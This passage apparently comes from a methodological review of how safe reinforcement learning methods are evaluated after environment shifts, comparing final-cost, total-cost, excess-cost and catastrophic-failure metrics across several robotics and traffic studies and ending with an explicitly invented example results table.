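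Tuning can matter more than any of these differences. On Point Push, tightening the limit on how far each update can change the policy raised the rewards of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which moved all three from below FOCOPS to above it.

These agents learned from scratch, so the results don't show which of the four would adapt most safely after a shift. It is also unclear whether CumViol includes the cost of exploration. One appendix describes the costs used to compute it as evaluated costs, while another says reported costs come from the training episodes.

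### Early, peak and late violations in changing traffic

In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy studies a simulated car learning to merge onto a highway while the traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness change, along with the noise in the car's sensors. The method forecasts how far conditions will shift in the near future and divides this by a threshold set from shifts that the agent has safely recovered from. If the ratio is above 1, the method treats the agent as unable to adapt in time. It then penalizes risky actions in the reward and lowers the level of predicted risk at which a shield starts replacing actions.

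The experiment compares the full method with the penalty alone, the shield alone, and a baseline with neither. Besides PeakRisk, the highest violation rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps, Tomashevskiy reports two averages over the K times at which the traffic switched:

$$\text{EarlyViol} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=\tau_k}^{\tau_k+999} v_t, \qquad \text{TailViol} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{2000}\sum_{t=\tau_k+3000}^{\tau_k+4999} v_t,$$

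where τ_k is the step of the k-th switch and v_t is 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. EarlyViol is thus the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a switch, and TailViol is the share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. The table gives means and 95% intervals over ten seeds of 20,000 steps each.

| Version | EarlyViol | PeakRisk | TailViol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.070 ± 0.005 |
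| Penalty only | 0.056 ± 0.022 | 0.042 ± 0.027 | 0.060 ± 0.005 |
| Shield only | 0.051 ± 0.012 | 0.034 ± 0.017 | 0.031 ± 0.006 |
| Full method | 0.044 ± 0.010 | 0.054 ± 0.010 | 0.040 ± 0.003 |

The full method is best on EarlyViol, and the shield alone is best on the other two metrics. An evaluator most concerned about the moments after a switch would choose the full method, and one concerned about bursts of violations would choose the shield.

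The evidence for this reversal is uneven. The full method leads the shield on EarlyViol by 0.007, about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The shield leads by about 2.3 standard errors on PeakRisk and three on TailViol. But the shield is one of two variants whose reported PeakRisk is too low to fit the published formulas. If its EarlyViol of 0.051 is right, its PeakRisk must be at least that high, and its PeakRisk lead over the full method almost disappears.

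When two methods are equally good, each will often lead on some metrics by chance. With three independent metrics, this happens three times in four. Metrics from the same log are correlated, which lowers that figure, but a split result still isn't evidence of a trade-off unless each difference is reliable on its own.

A larger problem is that EarlyViol and TailViol don't separate early violations from late ones. The traffic has a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each set of conditions lasts two steps on average, and the 1,000 steps after a switch contain about 500 more switches. Most steps in the run therefore belong to hundreds of "early" windows and hundreds of "tail" windows. As a result, EarlyViol is close to the average violation rate over the whole run, and TailViol is close to the same average without the first few thousand steps. The baseline's values, 0.069 and 0.070, are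 almost equal, as expected for an agent whose violation rate barely changes during the run.

Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the metrics don't measure recovery from an isolated switch. The study also includes runs with less frequent switching, but even in the slowest setting, where conditions have a 99% chance of staying the same at each step, each 1,000-step window contains about ten further switches. That chance would have to be about 99.99% for 90% of the windows to contain no further switch.

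The study reports no task reward either, so a car that merged less often could have scored better on all three metrics. The full method does score better than the baseline, since its interval is entirely below the baseline's on every metric, but the results don't establish which version of the method is safest.

### How the required reward changes the winner

A ranking can also depend on how well the agent has to perform. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated legged robots and counted falls until the average reward first reached a threshold and stayed there. Their method switches to a separate recovery policy whenever the robot leaves a region considered safe.

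On a simulated runner with a low threshold of 2,400, PPO-Lag succeeded on all ten seeds after about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded on nine after about eight. At thresholds of 2,850 and above, no rival succeeded on more seeds with fewer falls than SafeExplorer. On a four-legged robot, CPO had the fewest falls over all of training, averaging 838 against SafeExplorer's 866. But CPO did not reach the main threshold of 2,250 on any seed, while SafeExplorer reached it on all ten. The difference of 28 falls is also far smaller than SafeExplorer's standard deviation of 718.

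Daneshmand and colleagues plot falls against seven thresholds, so readers can apply their own requirement. But their agents learned from scratch, as in CRAX. The comparison also assumes that a working recovery policy already exists, and the totals exclude the falls needed to train one.

### How long the adapted policy will run

Final cost matters more the longer the adapted policy stays in use. Suppose A and C each run for N more episodes at their final costs after the ten episodes of adaptation. Their totals are then

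$$A:\ 355 + 10N, \qquad C:\ 210 + 20N.$$

A has the lower total when

$$355 + 10N < 210 + 20N \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N > 14.5.$$

A is therefore ahead from N = 15, or 25 episodes after the shift. In general, the break-even point is the difference in total adaptation cost divided by the difference in final cost. By the same calculation, A is ahead of B from N = 5.

N is the number of episodes between the end of adaptation and the next shift, so the better method depends on how often the environment changes. The table gives total costs over 1,000 episodes, assuming every shift triggers the same ten episodes of adaptation.

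| Episodes from one shift to the next | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35,500 | 21,000 |
| 20 | 22,750 | 20,500 |
| 25 | 20,200 | 20,400 |
| 50 | 15,100 | 20,200 |

A's total is about 70% higher than C's with a shift every ten episodes, when A never gets to use the policy it has learned, but 25% lower than C's with a shift every 50 episodes.

The break-even point is sensitive to errors in the measured final costs. If C's true final cost were 15 instead of 20, the break-even point would double, from 14.5 to 29 episodes. An evaluator who relies on this calculation therefore needs enough test episodes to measure both final costs accurately.

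The answer changes if only cost above the budget matters. The final costs of A and C are within the budget of 25, so further episodes add no excess. A's total excess stays at 180 and C's at 125, so A never overtakes C. B adds 3 per episode to its initial 30, so it has the lowest total excess up to N = 31, and C has the lowest from N = 32.

That assumes C's cost is 20 in every later episode. If one episode in ten had a cost of 155 and the rest had a cost of 5, the average would still be 20, but C's excess would grow by an average of 13 per episode, and A would overtake C from N = 5.

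The comparison should also include the frozen baseline. Its cost of 40 per episode gives it a total excess of 150 over ten episodes, which is less than A's 180. On this metric, adapting with A is worse than not adapting unless the new conditions last at least 13 episodes.

When the length of use is unknown, the evaluator can plot each method's total against N. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark for problems such as production scheduling and power storage, does something similar with reward and constraint violations. It identifies the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both, plots how their scores change with the weight given to safety, and names as best the one that leads over the largest part of the range. The plot is more useful than that overall choice, because someone who knows how much violations matter needs the winner at that particular weight. Applying the same idea to total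 adaptation cost and final cost eliminates B, since C is lower on both.

### When final cost should decide

Final cost is the right metric when all the adaptation happens in a simulator, where violations are not a problem, as *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If only the finished policy goes onto the robot, A's early violations, with costs of 120 and 80, use up only computing time.

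Many systems, however, deploy more than one policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents Dejavu, a method that trains each new candidate in a simulator and lets it replace the running policy only if it passes a safety test. The evaluation estimates the expected cost of every policy Dejavu deploys. This is a sensible way to count because it includes every policy that could do damage but leaves out harmless failures in the simulator. Dejavu met its safety requirement in all three test environments.

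A second argument for final cost is that some limits are soft. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers soft constraints appropriate when the limit expresses a preference, or when the system can recover from a violation, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. It reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. The third argument is long use, and the break-even calculation shows when it applies.

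The break-even calculation doesn't help if the harm is permanent, because it assumes later episodes in which a better policy can make up for earlier costs. If any episode with a cost above 100 wrecks the robot, A's run ends in episode 1 and C's in episode 5, and neither reaches its final cost. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), most research on safe exploration assumes that agents can recover from their errors. The paper instead studies the case in which one action can do irreparable harm.

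*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a four-legged robot's policies after training in a simulator. The table gives the number of falls and other mechanical failures during fine-tuning, averaged over four seeds.

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| The same, with a recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL: a small weight update, with a recovery policy | 0.0 | 2.0 |

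These counts matter more to someone who has to repair the robot than any measure of the finished policy does. They rank the methods in the same order on both tasks.

Frequent shifts also favour a total, because the agent then spends most of its time adapting. The same reasoning applies to reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) bounds the reward an agent loses over the whole of learning, which covers its performance while it learns as well as that of its last policy.

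An evaluator can combine the two kinds of metric by using one as a pass mark and the other to rank the methods that pass. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint at the end of training below every agent that satisfies it. Among agents that satisfy it, one beats another if it is better on either reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. Of the three example methods, B fails with a final cost of 28. If A and C earn the same reward, C beats A because C has a lower cost rate.

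Yet B is the only one of the three methods that would not have wrecked the robot. If 25 is a preference and 100 is a physical limit, the test should be whether any episode exceeds 100, and only B would pass. The table lists which metric should decide for each kind of harm.

| Situation | Deciding metric | Best in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All learning happens in a simulator | Final cost | A |
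| Each unit of cost does the same damage | Total cost until the next shift | C for shifts 10 to 24 episodes apart, A for longer gaps |
| Cost within the budget is harmless | Total excess cost until the next shift | B for shifts 10 to 41 episodes apart, C for longer gaps |
| One bad episode does permanent damage | Share of runs with an episode above the damage level | B |

The evaluator should choose the row before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developers of A, B and C can each choose the row that favors their own method.

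### A model results table

The deciding metric should appear beside the others, so that a reader with different priorities can make a different choice. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a good set of measures for finished policies. It tests one policy from each of ten seeds for 1,000 episodes, then reports interquartile means with intervals, the share of safe episodes, the largest violation in all 10,000 episodes, and the safety rate of the worst seed. Interquartile means can hide a dangerous seed, but the last two figures would reveal it. A table about adaptation needs similar figures for the whole adaptation period.

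Readers also need a way to check the numbers. The text of *SLowRL* reports 27 failures for jumping with full fine-tuning and a recovery policy, but its table reports 17.5. The text also describes SLowRL as free of failures on all seeds, but the table shows an average of 2.0 for jumping. The ranking is the same with either set of figures, but readers could only tell which are right from the logs.

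*Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of how a leaderboard for robot policies scores safety, recommends publishing logs of each episode so that others can apply a corrected scoring rule without running the robots again. It also recommends stating the versions of the simulator and scoring program and testing the scoring with a policy that does nothing. Finally, it recommends reporting cost separately for successful and failed episodes, to show whether a method's cost depends on how often it completes the task.

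The example table below reports an invented experiment with ten seeds, an adaptation period of 100 episodes and a budget of 25. The ± figures are 95% intervals over seeds.

| Measure | Frozen baseline | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds that reached the target reward | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Final reward, as a share of reward before the shift | 61% ± 3 | 97% ± 2 | 92% ± 5 |
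| Final cost per episode | 40 ± 1 | 12 ± 2 | 17 ± 2 |
| **Total adaptation cost (deciding metric)** | 4,000 ± 100 | 2,450 ± 310 | 1,720 ± 140 |
| Total excess cost | 1,560 ± 90 | 780 ± 190 | 96 ± 30 |
| Share of episodes over budget | 88% | 21% | 8% |
| Mean cost of successful / failed episodes | 37 / 43 | 18 / 40 | 16 / 19 |
| Worst episode, averaged over seeds | 71 ± 5 | 164 ± 28 | 52 ± 7 |
| Worst episode on any seed | 83 | 231 | 69 |
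| Share of actions that the shield replaced | n/a | n/a | 11% |

The following statement could accompany it:

The evaluators chose total adaptation cost as the deciding metric before the experiment, because each step in contact with an obstacle does about the same damage and the floor changes about every 150 episodes. Each such step costs 1. Every method started from the same ten policies, one per seed, and adapted for 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, after the simulated floor changed from dry to wet at step 0. The totals for the two learning methods include every learning episode but no pretraining or test episodes. Final reward and final cost come from 100 further test episodes per seed, without exploratory actions. Fine-tuning with a shield had a lower total than fine-tuning without one, by 730 ± 280 when paired by seed. If both methods continued at their final costs until episode 150,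 the totals would be 2,570 with the shield and 3,050 without it. Fine-tuning without a shield would have the lower total only if the floor stayed wet for more than 146 episodes after adaptation. One seed with the shield never reached the target of 90% of the reward before the change. The table includes that seed; without it, the average total is 1,750. Both learning methods went over budget during adaptation, so neither was safe throughout. The experiment tested only one kind of shift, in a simulator. The step-by-step logs, the seeds, and the versions of the simulator and scoring program accompany these results.
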